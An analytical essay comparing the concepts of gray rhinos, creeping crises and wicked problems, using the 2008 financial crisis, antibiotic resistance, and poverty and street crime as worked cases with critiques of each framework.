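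Panic followed in 2008. The government rescued Bear Stearns, took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, let Lehman go bankrupt and then saved AIG. The Commission concluded that this inconsistency made the panic worse, which is roughly what Wucker expects of decisions at this stage. Action came last. In *The 2008 Financial Crisis*, Kling quotes a newspaper account of Paulson on one knee before Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, begging her to save his rescue plan.

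The stages fit the government better than the financial industry. Goldman Sachs was betting against mortgages before the crash, so it had reached the action stage while others were in denial. Angelides said that Wall Street created more than $1.6 trillion of new mortgage securities from the autumn of 2006 onwards, when house prices were already falling. Wucker accepts that borrowers, lenders and policymakers were at different stages, which means the five stages are hardly a sequence that a crisis goes through. They are more useful as a list of reasons why particular people do nothing, because the reason helps identify what those people need, such as evidence for a regulator in denial or a deadline for one who is muddling.

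### Whether the crisis was avoidable

The Commission's first conclusion was that the crisis was avoidable. It said financiers and officials had ignored warnings, which it called "a big miss, not a stumble." It also listed powers that regulators already had and did not use. The Federal Reserve could have set prudent lending standards, the Securities and Exchange Commission could have made the investment banks hold more capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have restrained Citigroup.

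Six of the ten commissioners supported this report and four dissented, as CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) reported, and the Commission produced three separate accounts of the crisis. R Street Institute's *Sizing Up the FCIC Report Five Years Later* (2016) summarises a later event at which one of the dissenters, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, spoke under the heading "A political commission".

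The most serious dissent is about what caused the crisis. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, in *Dissenting Statement*, pointed out that Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland had housing bubbles too, and that some of these countries made little use of American-style mortgage securities. Credit had also become cheap for commercial property and other assets. If the dissenters are right, stricter American mortgage rules would have prevented less of the damage than the majority believed.

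Their argument does much less to weaken the claim that the crisis was foreseeable, because a bubble in half a dozen countries is, if anything, easier to notice than a bubble in one. Wucker only has to show that the crisis was foreseeable to call it a gray rhino, but to blame anyone for it she has to show that it was avoidable. Her best evidence for both is the investment banks' thin capital, which regulators could measure and had the power to change.

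### The case for a black swan

Taleb's book came out in 2007, and many people used it to explain the crisis. They had a serious argument, because the crisis surprised most economists. According to the IMF (2014), macroeconomics courses taught that deposit insurance had largely ended bank runs, and that central banks could lend to solvent banks if one happened anyway. A run on the core of the American financial system was far from what these economists expected.

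The World Economic Forum's *Two myths about the 2008 crisis* (2018) quotes a former member of George W. Bush's administration who believes that crises are unpredictable in cause, timing and severity. The article counters that panics don't strike at random and become far more likely when house prices fall and banks with a lot of debt face huge losses. Nobody could predict the day Lehman's lenders would panic, but anyone who knew how little capital the investment banks had could see that a small loss might be enough to cause a panic.

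Still, the Commission itself found that senior officials who knew about the housing bubble, or at least about the debate over it, did not realise that its bursting could threaten the whole system. Taleb allows an event to be a black swan for one observer and not for another, so the system's collapse may have been a black swan for these officials. It can't have been one for Rajan, who had described the mechanism three years earlier. Officials who had heard him, or could have read his paper, have a weaker claim to have met a black swan than the victims of September 11.

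Wucker concedes part of this, writing that the crisis was "a Black Swan for some". She explains it using the word for a group of rhinos, a "crash". She told Jaye that there were several obvious dangers in 2007 and 2008, and that the black swan emerged when they interacted and created a problem much bigger than any of them. That interaction was very hard to predict.

Suppose a financial system faces five dangers, each with a 20 per cent chance of striking in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all five strike in the same year is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000. If the first always sets off the other four, the chance is one in five. Two analysts could therefore agree on the probability of each danger but differ about 600-fold on the probability of all five striking together. Officials made this kind of mistake before 2008 by believing that financial firms had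 spread their risks when the firms had concentrated them.

In 2017, Wucker said that a group of gray rhinos stands behind every supposed black swan, which was too strong a claim. When Siddiqi (2019) interviewed her for *The Very Obviousness of a Problem Makes Us Vulnerable to Ignoring It*, she said "nearly every". The weaker claim allows for September 11, when people held scattered facts but no one had a visible threat to ignore. It also keeps the practical point that regulators don't need to predict how dangers will combine if they can reduce them one at a time.

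### Gray rhinos in Chinese financial policy

The term "gray rhino" has had its greatest political success in China. On 17 July 2017, two days after a conference at which the country's leaders set financial policy for the next five years, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily ran a front-page warning about financial risk, telling readers to guard against both black swans and gray rhinos (CNNMoney, 2017). *China to tame 'gray rhinos'* (Goldkorn, 2017) translates an explainer from the newspaper, which describes a massive, slow animal that people can see clearly in the distance but that will gore them if it charges.

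The same day, the Shenzhen index of smaller companies fell 4.3 per cent and ChiNext, a market for high-tech firms, fell 5.1 per cent. Wucker told Jaye that investors had understood the gray rhino as a sign of a coming crackdown on speculation, and she saw the drop as proof of the concept's power in China.

The evidence for that is thin. A Dow Jones report, published as Fox Business' *Xi Jinping's Comments Spook Chinese Stock Markets*, attributed the same fall to President Xi Jinping's stern words about debt at the conference and to fear that regulators would go on approving new share listings quickly. It did not mention rhinos. Investors probably reacted to the prospect of tighter regulation, and would have done so whatever metaphor the newspaper had used. The same doubt applies to Siddiqi's claim that Xi moved markets again in January 2019 by warning of gray rhinos.

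SAIF's *Identifying 'gray rhinos' key to reducing their risk* (2017) reports that a top Chinese policymaking office applied the term to shadow banking (lending outside the regular banks), the property bubble, the debts of state firms and local governments, and illegal fundraising. The New York Times, as summarised by China-US Focus (2017), applied it to indebted conglomerates such as Anbang, HNA and Dalian Wanda, which the government was starting to rein in.

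Chinese readers gave Wucker several explanations for her book's popularity, and the most convincing to her was that the book made it acceptable to talk about things that frightened people. That is plausible, but it also matters who gives the warnings. In Wucker's book, people warn leaders who don't want to listen, whereas in China the leaders issued the warning themselves and so could also decide which obvious dangers counted.

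### The problem of hindsight

The crisis is easier to call "highly probable" now than it was at the time. The leaders in the 2007 survey ranked an asset-price collapse first for severity but only sixth for likelihood, and most people in the 2005 poll who saw a bubble expected it to keep growing. The warnings also look unified only in hindsight, because the FBI was worried about fraud, Greenspan about two companies and Rajan about hidden losses.

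People also forget warnings about crises that didn't happen. A major systemic failure of the financial system ranked first in the World Economic Forum's 2013 survey, but no collapse like that of 2008 followed in the next few years. In a talk at the Carnegie Council on 22 June 2016, Wucker listed her own top gray rhinos. The first was the break-up of the European Union. Britain voted to leave the next day, but no other member left in the following years. The second was a shock to financial markets, which she listed partly because share prices were more than double their post-crisis low. A year later, American share indexes were near record highs.

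Wucker's chapter contains the right method for testing such warnings. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers discussed whether cold weather could make its rocket seals fail, but they looked only at launches where the seals had given trouble. If they had included the launches without seal trouble, they would have seen how dangerous the cold was. Similarly, judging how reliable financial warnings are requires including the years when people gave warnings and nothing happened, which Wucker's list of people who foresaw 2008 doesn't do.

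As a hypothetical example of such a count, suppose that a major crisis starts in 4 per cent of years, and that experts give loud warnings before 90 per cent of crises but also in 30 per cent of ordinary years. The chance that a loud warning precedes a crisis is then (0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.3), or about 11 per cent. A warning nearly triples the probability of a crisis, but eight out of nine warnings are false alarms. The economist Willem Buiter accepts that people know some of the drivers of financial crises, but he also doubts that they know enough to see the next one coming.

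Wucker counts the refusal to recognise an obvious threat as part of the gray rhino phenomenon, so a banker with good reasons to doubt a warning can look just like one in denial. His doubts then seem to confirm the threat.

The best reply is that leaders should take precautions even when a crisis is unlikely. The 2008 crisis destroyed nearly $11 trillion of household wealth in the United States. If the probability of that loss was 11 per cent, the expected loss was about $1.2 trillion, and precautions that prevented a tenth of it would have been worth about $120 billion. Higher capital requirements would also have helped in any financial crisis, whichever warning turned out to be true. Anyone could have worked out before the crisis that a firm with $1 of capital for every $40 of assets can't survive a 3 per cent fall in the value of those assets.

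I find nothing in this reply that rescues the words "highly probable", however.

This reply justifies acting on a danger that is merely possible but takes little to reduce. By that standard, many of Taleb's grey swans would also be gray rhinos.

### The six questions

1. What kind of thing does the term name? A threat that people are neglecting. The American housing bubble was already a gray rhino in 2005, three years before Lehman failed, whereas a black swan needs an event.

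2. Who could foresee it? By definition, a reasonable person. In practice Rajan and Shiller saw large parts of the 2008 crisis, and many officials saw the bubble without seeing what it could do. With a black swan, the observer has no such warning to miss.

3. How fast does it build? Usually slowly, and then very fast. The bubble grew for about six years, and the worst of the panic took weeks.

4. Why do people neglect it? Bankers' pay rewarded big bets, regulators trusted markets to correct themselves, and officials misread the first failures. Wucker's stages are mainly an answer to this question.

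5. Whom does it harm? Wucker's definition doesn't specify. By early 2011 four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and more than 26 million people were out of work, unable to find full-time work or no longer looking. Goldman Sachs had profited from its bets against mortgages.

6. What action does the term call for? It calls on leaders to deal with the threat they can see, while Taleb's advice is to prepare for the ones they can't. For the banks of 2007, both would have meant holding more capital.

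## Antibiotic resistance as a creeping crisis

Crisis researchers use antibiotic resistance, the ability of bacteria to survive drugs that used to kill them, as a model case of a creeping crisis. It has grown for decades without a moment like the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008, after which nobody could deny that there was a financial crisis and governments acted within weeks. Resistance kills more than a million people a year, and most governments have a plan for dealing with it.

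### Four features and two variables

Boin and colleagues published their definition in April 2020. A creeping crisis, as they describe it, has four features:

- A threat to values that a society widely shares, or to systems that keep people alive, develops over time and across places.
- Precursor events foreshadow it.
- Politicians and the public give it varying amounts of attention.
- The authorities address it "impartially or insufficiently".

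"Impartially" must be a slip for "partially", since an impartial response would not be a problem. *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021) reprints the word but also describes the feature as a partial or insufficient response. The book contains eight case studies, including one on antibiotic resistance by Alina Engström.

The researchers track two variables, the threat and the attention people pay to it. In an earthquake, both rise on the same day. In a creeping crisis, the threat grows slowly, sometimes stalling or shrinking for a while, and attention comes in bursts that don't match changes in the threat. The case studies look separately at experts, journalists and politicians, because one group can be alarmed while the others are calm.

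The variables also affect each other. If officials deal well with a symptom, people stop worrying and the cause persists. If the threat finally becomes an open crisis, politicians may rush into measures that make it worse. The three researchers admit they don't really know why such threats speed up, stall or reverse, and they have no unit for measuring attention.

### How using antibiotics makes them fail

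Bacteria were evolving defences against natural antibiotics long before people made drugs from them, but heavy use of those drugs has made resistance more common. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and a thousand of them happen to have a mutation that protects them from a certain drug. A course of the drug that kills all but one in a million of the others leaves about a thousand ordinary bacteria and a thousand resistant ones, so in a few days the resistant share rises from one in a million to one half. The patient's immune system will often kill the survivors, but if some reach another person first, the drug may not work for that person.

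Every use of an antibiotic adds to the threat of resistance, even when the drug does no good. Engström's chapter gives many examples of such needless use. Doctors who lack good tests prescribe antibiotics just in case, or choose one that kills many kinds of bacteria when a narrower drug would do. Patients believe that antibiotics work against viruses. Farmers give animals antibiotics to make them grow faster, partly because shoppers want cheap meat.

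New drugs hid the problem for a time, because between 1940 and 1960 researchers found antibiotics about as fast as bacteria became resistant to the old ones. Drug companies then moved to more profitable medicines, and nobody discovered a new class of antibiotic from 1987 to 2011.

Resistance also spreads from place to place. In 2007, doctors found a gene in a patient in India that protects bacteria against carbapenems, antibiotics of last resort. By 2010 it was in surface water in Indian cities, and by 2013 it had reached other parts of the world. Researchers have since found it in the High Arctic, where hardly anyone lives.

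By 2023 about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant to antibiotics, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*, a review article, reports that between 2018 and 2023 resistance rose in more than 40 per cent of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO tracks, by 5 to 15 per cent a year on average. At 10 per cent a year, a rate doubles in about seven years. But 48 per cent of countries sent WHO no data in 2023, and about half of those that did lacked the means to produce reliable figures.

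### Deaths now and in 2050

Deaths from antibiotic resistance are hard to count because many of the people who die were already very ill. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) gives two estimates for 2021. It counts 1.14 million deaths as "attributable" to resistance, meaning that they would not have happened if drugs could still have treated the resistant infections. It counts 4.71 million as "associated" with resistance, meaning that they would not have happened if the people with resistant infections had had no infection at all.

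The same researchers forecast 1.91 million attributable and 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050. *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026) reports a cumulative total that fits the attributable count. If annual deaths rise from about 1.1 million to 1.9 million, they average about 1.5 million, or about 39 million over 26 years.

These forecasts are lower than the best-known one, from a 2016 review that the British government commissioned from the economist Jim O'Neill. The review's estimate was 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Scientists criticised it, but it did more than any other estimate to put resistance on the political agenda.

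Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80 per cent among people aged 70 and over. Vaccines and cleaner water reduced serious infections among children, while the number of old people rose. Deaths are forecast to increase by about 70 per cent between 2022 and 2050, but the years of healthy life lost are forecast to increase by only about 9 per cent, because most of the additional deaths will be among old people. So part of the crisis's growth comes from ageing populations rather than more resistant bacteria.

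The estimates could be too low. *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*, an article from the vaccine alliance Gavi, describes a study of nearly 10,000 patients with severe infections caught in 41 Asian hospitals. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and the severity of each case, the researchers attributed 19.8 per cent of the deaths to resistance, compared with 10.5 per cent in earlier modelling. Resistance raised the risk of death most in the poorer countries and made little difference to it in the rich ones.

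Rich countries are affected too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that resistant bacteria and fungi cause 9.7 million infections and 50,800 deaths a year in the United States (IDSA Reporter, *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats*, 2026). Those figures are well above the agency's 2019 estimates (Cara, *Superbugs Are Winning—and They’re Now Killing 50,000 Americans a Year*, 2026).

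### Outbreaks that look like isolated incidents

In the early 2000s, a resistant strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia and blood infections, led to scattered outbreaks in hospitals across New York City. It spread through the United States, and in 2005 it turned up in France in a patient who had been in a New York hospital. In 2006 it spread rapidly through Israel's hospitals. The Israeli health ministry had no system for detecting the threat, so a group of infection specialists began to meet regularly, share their data and work out a response.

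Each of these outbreaks was a precursor event. Engström finds that local leaders lose interest in an outbreak once they have contained it. That is understandable, because a hospital manager can isolate patients and disinfect wards but can't change how a whole country prescribes drugs.

The Israeli case is less discouraging because people did learn something general from the incident, though it took a few experts to carry the lesson abroad. One of the specialists, Mitchell Schwaber, later worked with a committee funded by the World Health Organization to write global guidelines on bacteria of this kind.

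A typhoid outbreak in Pakistan between 2016 and 2018 had 8,188 reported cases. In 5,274 of them, nearly two thirds, the bacteria were resistant to most of the usual drugs. Six travellers brought the strain to Britain and the United States, where a doctor treating one of them would have seen only a single unusual case.

The term "precursor event" doesn't quite fit these outbreaks, because it suggests that the real crisis has yet to come, and resistant infections already kill over a million people a year. The Quadripartite's *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2026) calls resistance "no longer a distant threat but a present reality". The outbreaks are precursors only of a worse stage, when doctors can no longer cure common infections and routine operations become dangerous.

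### Plenty of attention, and mostly from experts

The World Health Organization passed its first resolution on resistance in 1998, and the European Union set up a surveillance network the same year. In 2014 David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, warned of a return to "the dark ages of medicine". A global action plan followed in 2015, the United Nations held a special meeting in 2016, and the G20 discussed the problem in 2017.

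Newspaper coverage has been less steady. Engström reports that its tone changed in 1997, when journalists began to write about "killer superbugs". North American papers still rarely explain how resistance develops, so readers learn to fear it without learning that taking antibiotics for a cold contributes to it. British and American coverage of a resistant strain discovered in India was more fearful than Indian coverage. Warnings seldom coincide with outbreaks, so people hear about the danger when there is no outbreak nearby and get no explanation when there is one.

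All this makes it awkward to call resistance a neglected threat. Boin and his co-editors write at one point that lack of attention is a key characteristic of a creeping crisis, but their definition requires only that attention vary. Attention to almost anything varies, so this part of the definition excludes very little. Resistance qualifies as a creeping crisis mainly because the response to it has been inadequate.

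In 2026, 173 countries told the World Health Organization that they had a plan for tackling antimicrobial resistance, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22 per cent of countries said they had the money for their plan and had fully carried it out. The World Health Assembly approved a new global strategy in May 2026, although only 10 per cent of countries had reported setting aside money of their own for their plans in 2024, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*.

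### Why the neglect lasts

The 2021 book compares all eight of its cases, which range from a cyberattack to migration, and concludes that ignorance was not the main problem. In every case, it was easy to find a network of experts who understood the threat. The book offers five explanations for why so little happened, and antibiotic resistance supports some of them better than others.

**Cautious expert language.** Scientists must state how uncertain they are, and careful forecasts rarely move people to act. The book's example is the Dutch province of Groningen, where gas extraction caused earthquakes and experts estimated the likelihood and damage of a larger one. In the case of antibiotic resistance, O'Neill's round figure of 10 million deaths made headlines, while Naghavi and colleagues produced a more rigorous but less quotable forecast of between 1.56 and 2.26 million attributable deaths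 for 2050.

Hospital outbreaks can draw attention away from the wider problem of antibiotic resistance. After a near miss at a busy airport, investigators find the controller who wasn't concentrating, and people consider the matter closed without asking whether too many planes use the airport. People treat outbreaks the same way, and the better a hospital handles one, the sooner they forget it.

**Weak framing.** The editors' explanation that people lack the words for a disaster that has not happened yet fits resistance badly. England's chief medical officer has spoken of an "antibiotic apocalypse", and Engström herself concludes that describing resistance as a crisis has not been enough to bring about a response.

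**Dependence on the cause.** The Dutch government was slow to recognise the earthquakes because it earned a great deal from the gas. Antibiotics are a harder case because the people who depend on them most have the best reasons for doing so. A family without clean water can't be expected to protect strangers from resistant bacteria in twenty years by giving up a cheap medicine that works today.

*Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) compares antibiotic use and resistance in 114 countries. It estimates that if the world used 10 per cent fewer antibiotics, about 38,000 fewer people would die of resistance each year. That is only 0.5 per cent of all deaths from bacterial disease, and in sub-Saharan Africa the figure is 0.34 per cent. Because the study compares whole countries, it can't prove that cutting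 use would have exactly this effect. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. Many people still die because they get no antibiotic at all, so a government that simply restricts the drugs could kill more patients than it saves.

Officials often fail to imagine a threat at home and treat it as something that happens abroad. Magnus Ekengren, one of the book's editors, says in the Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* that officials he interviewed about Covid-19 had the facts and figures from other countries but acted only once the pandemic affected their own work. The same may be true of resistance. In a rich Asian hospital where resistant infections are hardly deadlier than others, the director has to imagine the harm that the director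 of a poorer hospital can see on the ward.

Dependence seems the most important of the five, because it would remain even if experts spoke plainly and officials could easily imagine the crisis. The editors quote an old remark about politics, "no solution, no problem", meaning that people prefer not to see a danger if they can't bear to give up its cause. Dependence also explains why nobody takes charge. Patients, doctors, farmers and drug companies all contribute to resistance, and a minister who takes responsibility for it can expect blame for the next outbreak and, like Taleb's legislator, no credit for the ones that never happen.

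### Why it is not a black swan

Boin and his co-editors say that creeping crises are not black swans, because experts have studied them thoroughly and keep warning about them. Antibiotic resistance is clearly not a black swan under Taleb's definition. Nobody who had read the 1998 resolution could be surprised that resistance exists or that it is growing. A particular strain can still surprise a hospital, but any familiar danger can surprise people in that narrow way.

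However, the argument doesn't work with their looser 2020 definition of a black swan, because it includes known risks. They also make the distinction less clear by giving September 11 as the classic failure of imagination. Officials had not imagined that attack beforehand, whereas health ministers have fully understood the problem of antibiotic resistance for years.

### Creeping crises and gray rhinos

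Like a creeping crisis, a gray rhino is a visible danger that people neglect, so many threats are both. The 2008 financial crisis is one, since Boin and his co-editors count it among the creeping crises. But Wucker requires a gray rhino to be highly probable and says little about its speed, so one can arrive fast. She counts seasonal flu, which arrives within a few weeks every winter, as a recurring rhino, but nobody would call it a creeping crisis.

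A creeping crisis must build up slowly and meet with a weak response, but it need not be likely to end in disaster. The editors accept that some creeping crises go away and that only a few do real damage. One of their examples is the personal data that companies and governments are accumulating. This might lead to a disaster for democracy or only to a long series of embarrassing leaks, and it would be a creeping crisis either way. To call it a gray rhino, one would have to show that the disaster was likely.

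Whether antibiotic resistance is a gray rhino as well as a creeping crisis depends on which future one means. Well over a million deaths a year in 2050 is about as probable as forecasts get, so that future is both. The collapse of modern medicine that Cameron warned about is harder to call a gray rhino. In their most likely scenario, Naghavi and colleagues expect deaths to rise by 70 per cent, not tenfold, and they don't forecast a world without working antibiotics. Such a collapse could still happen, and its slow growth and the poor preparation for it are enough to make it a creeping crisis.

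This makes "creeping crisis" the more useful term for a danger whose probability is unknown. The term is also easier to misuse, because almost any slow trend that worries someone could qualify.

### Clear only in hindsight?

An incident is a precursor only if something larger is building up, and often nobody can be sure of that until later. Boin and his co-editors concede that the emergence of a crisis is easy to see only in retrospect, which doesn't help the people who have to detect one. Their eight cases don't resolve this problem, because researchers had already recognised each as serious. As with the warnings before 2008, a fair test would have to include the worrying trends that came to nothing. The objection is weaker for antibiotic resistance, which already causes deaths that researchers can count, than for threats that so far consist mostly of warnings.

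### The six questions

1. What kind of thing does the term name? A threat together with an inadequate response to it. If governments dealt with resistance properly, bacteria would go on evolving but there would no longer be a creeping crisis. A chronic problem such as poverty does not count, because it is not new.

2. Who could foresee it? Specialists, decades ago, and any health minister who read what they wrote. What they could not foresee was the scale, and the estimates of deaths are still changing.

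3. How fast does it build? Over decades, with outbreaks that can sweep through a country's hospitals in months. Resistance has no clear beginning, and Engström doubts that it will ever have an end.

4. Why do people neglect it? Mainly because they depend on antibiotics and because hospitals deal with each outbreak as it comes. Wucker's bankers kept quiet to protect their jobs. Most people who take an unnecessary antibiotic have no idea that they are doing anything wrong.

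5. Whom does it harm? Mostly old people, and patients in poorer countries. The definition refers to the values and systems of a whole society, which makes it easy to overlook who dies, whereas Nixon makes that the centre of slow violence.

6. What action does the term call for? Attention that lasts after an outbreak is over, and action against causes as well as symptoms. Boin and his co-editors warn that drastic measures can cost a government its public support if it takes them too early. They suggest treating each measure as an experiment, watching for side effects and changing course if necessary. For antibiotics that means governments need to be able to measure resistance, and only 36 per cent of countries report a national laboratory equipped to test for the main resistant bacteria and fungi.

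## Street crime and poverty as wicked problems

People have argued about street crime and poverty for generations without agreeing on exactly what the problem is. By contrast, specialists agree on what antibiotic resistance is, and a laboratory can measure it.

Rittel and Webber, professors of design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, used street crime and poverty as examples in the 1973 paper that introduced wicked problems. They presented an early version in December 1969, when Americans were protesting against urban renewal schemes, highway routes and policing. Professionals had earned their standing by paving streets, piping in clean water and building sewers, which nearly everyone wanted. Rittel and Webber thought planners were now applying the same methods to a different kind of problem.

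### Chess puzzles and the ten properties

Rittel and Webber call the older kind of problem "tame". A chess player trying to force checkmate in five moves has a tame problem, and so does a chemist working out the structure of an unknown compound. Both know what the task is and can tell whether they have completed it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can check a proposed solution by trying every reply. A wrong answer has no lasting consequences, because the player can set up the pieces again.

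A wicked problem has none of these advantages. Rittel and Webber use "wicked" to mean malignant like a growth, vicious like a circle or tricky like a leprechaun, without implying malice. They do, however, find it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as if it were tame.

They list ten properties of wicked problems. Three of them make the problem hard to define:

- It has no definitive formulation (property 1).
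- It can always be a symptom of another problem (8). Street crime may be a symptom of poverty, or of moral decay.
- People can explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines what they do about it (9).

Four make it hard to know whether an answer is right or complete:

- It has no stopping rule (2). Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience.
- Solutions are good or bad, not true or false (3), and the people entitled to judge them have different interests and values.
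- No immediate or final test of a solution exists (4), because its consequences spread for years and may come to outweigh its benefits.
- Nobody can list all the possible solutions (6). For street crime, Rittel and Webber's suggestions run from disarming the police to giving would-be thieves free loot.

The other three make mistakes costly:

- Every solution is a "one-shot operation" (5), which leaves traces that nobody can undo.
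- Every wicked problem is essentially unique (7), so a subway plan that suits San Francisco may fail in a city where commuters have different habits.
- The planner has no right to be wrong (10). Scientists don't blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails, but planners are liable for what they do to people's lives.

### Poverty and the search for a definition

A planner who starts by defining poverty as low income has to say what causes low income. If she blames a weak regional economy, she has already begun to recommend investment. If she blames a lack of skills, the problem now includes the schools, and she must decide what is wrong with them. If she blames ill health, she needs information about clinics. Rittel and Webber point out that someone who counts poor mental health services as part of poverty has already named better services as part of the solution. If the services lack community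 centres, the solution is to provide some, and if the centres give inadequate treatment, the solution is to train the staff.

The planner therefore can't gather all the facts before looking for a solution, because she doesn't know which facts matter until she has some solution in mind. Rittel and Webber were attacking the "systems approach" of the military and the space programme, whose textbooks taught engineers to understand the problem, collect and analyse information, and then work out an answer. They argued that mathematical methods of finding the best plan become useful only after somebody has made the most important decisions.

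For example, suppose a town has 1,000 people whose incomes are $100 a year below the poverty line, 100 people who are $5,000 below it, and $100,000 to spend. If the planners want as few poor people as possible, they should give $100 to each of the 1,000. The number of poor people then falls from 1,100 to 100, but the poorest get nothing. If the planners want to help the people in deepest need, they should give $1,000 to each of the poorest 100, which leaves the number of poor people unchanged. The calculations are simple, and the difficulty is in choosing which measure of poverty to use.

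Rittel and Webber go too far, though, when they write that finding the problem is "the same thing as finding the solution". Aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them, and a cash payment can help a family whether its poverty began with a closed factory or an illness. A government that blames poverty on a lack of jobs also still has to work out how to create them. But the way people describe poverty does determine which remedies they consider.

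Planners also have to choose how far up the chain of causes to go. Rittel and Webber advise them to tackle a problem at as high a level as possible rather than merely treat symptoms, but the higher the level, the harder it is to do anything. Small steps can make later changes harder. An office that computerises its paperwork may save money, but the new system reinforces old habits and gives power to the people who control the information, so the office's structure becomes harder to change. Members of an organisation tend to see problems at a level below their own, so a police chief is likely to ask for better equipment.

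### Street crime and the policy that never fails

According to Rittel and Webber, scientists reject a hypothesis if its conditions hold but the effect it predicts does not follow. In their example, a city decides that street crime is due to a shortage of police and hires more officers. Over the next few years, arrests go up. Offences also go up, but slightly more slowly than the national economy grows.

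Opponents of the policy can point out that crime has risen. Supporters can reply that it would have risen even faster without the new officers, that an unusual number of criminals moved in, or that it is too early to tell. They can even claim success because arrests are up. Each reply might be true, and supporters can give any of them without abandoning the original idea.

Rittel and Webber argue that nobody can decisively test whether bad laws, too many guns or even too many police cause street crime, because every case is unique and planners cannot run rigorous experiments. They therefore conclude that the choice of explanation is logically arbitrary. They admit to some exaggeration when they write that "everybody picks that explanation of a discrepancy which fits his intentions best".

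### The freeway and the objection from experiments

The freeway is the paper's best illustration of why planners can't experiment. A city can't build one as a test and then easily correct it. By the time planners discover that it has divided a neighbourhood or filled up with traffic, the money has been spent and many people's lives have changed permanently. Demolishing it would be another large project with its own victims. Rittel and Webber say the same of nearly all public services. For example, the effects of an experimental school curriculum follow pupils into adult life.

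This is true of freeways but much less true of police patrols. A government could take 100 similar police districts and send extra patrols to 50 of them, chosen at random. If offences rose by 3 per cent in those districts and by 8 per cent in the rest, supporters of the patrols would be right to say that crime would otherwise have been worse. If offences rose by 8 per cent in both groups, they would be wrong, and they couldn't blame an influx of criminals, which would have affected both groups about equally. They could still say it was too early to tell, unless everyone had agreed beforehand on a date for judging the results.

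The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos make a similar objection in the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*. Rittel and Webber had written that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail". Arrhenius and Roussos think this was hardly true even in 1973, and they point to Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty.

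The objection weakens the fifth and ninth properties but leaves the first and third mostly intact. A trial can show that patrols cut offences by five percentage points, but not whether the reduction justifies the resentment of innocent people whom officers stop and search, or whether crime was the city's real problem. Even the factual result may mislead if thieves move to districts without patrols.

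### Is nearly every problem wicked?

Rittel and Webber say that wicked problems include "nearly all public policy issues", so the term is a poor way to tell one policy issue from another. Arrhenius and Roussos object that Rittel and Webber's list of ten properties is so vague that every social problem is wicked on a broad reading and almost none is on a narrow one. They had already made this argument in a 2023 discussion note, *Wicked Problems*.

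Some evidence supports the narrow reading. For *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Guy Peters and Matthew Tarpey surveyed policy experts, who thought few policy problems, if any, had all the attributes. The survey measured opinions, and experts may underrate the difficulty of a field they know well. Still, it is a problem for the concept if people who work on policy rarely find a pure example. Peters and Tarpey still think the individual attributes are useful for understanding a problem and designing a response.

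Arrhenius and Roussos argue that science is much less tame than Rittel and Webber assumed. Climate researchers, for instance, disagree about how to model equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The dispute is technical, but its outcome affects what governments should do, so it takes on some of the complexity of a political problem.

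Rittel and Webber called their own contrast a "cartoon", meant to make the distinction clear, but many later users have taken it literally. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, add that writers on public administration have adopted the term "wicked problem" while paying hardly any attention to the planning dilemmas behind it. One of those dilemmas is fairness. Rittel and Webber argued that no theory can determine which distribution of income or opportunity is best in a divided society, and a planner can't solve this by collecting better data.

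### Degrees of wickedness

The obvious fix is to treat wickedness as a matter of degree. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, classify problems by their nature and the people involved, and suggest which kinds of collaboration suit each type. According to a summary by ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, they think much writing on wicked problems treats anything short of complete transformation as failure. They would rather judge a government on whether it has made progress or is managing the problem better. By that standard, a policy that cut child poverty by a third would be a success, even if people still disagreed about what poverty is.

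Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe go further and reject the concept altogether. In *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), they argue that policy researchers had better ways of describing public problems before Rittel and Webber. They replace wickedness with "problematicity", the distance between the people inquiring into a problem. This distance is mainly political and comes from differences in ideas, interests, institutions and ways of working. Problematicity is high only if people keep these distances so wide that they can't reach even partial answers. A practitioner can therefore make progress by breaking a large question into smaller ones. For example, two parties that will never agree on why people are poor may still agree to feed hungry children at school.

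This works well for poverty and street crime, where much of the difficulty comes from disagreement, but less well for the freeway. Even if everyone in the city wanted the road, building it would still be irreversible, and nobody would know all its consequences in advance.

*Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* defends the sharp distinction, arguing that "wicked" and "tame" are different types of difficulty and not points on a scale. It also argues that the terms describe how the range of possibilities changes as people perceive a problem and respond to it, not the problem itself. A traffic engineer told to move 2,000 more cars an hour has a tame task. Once residents ask why the city wants more cars, the same road becomes a wicked problem. This fits Rittel and Webber's warning about taming a problem too early. On this view, though, nobody can draw up a list of wicked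 problems, which is what most people want the term for.

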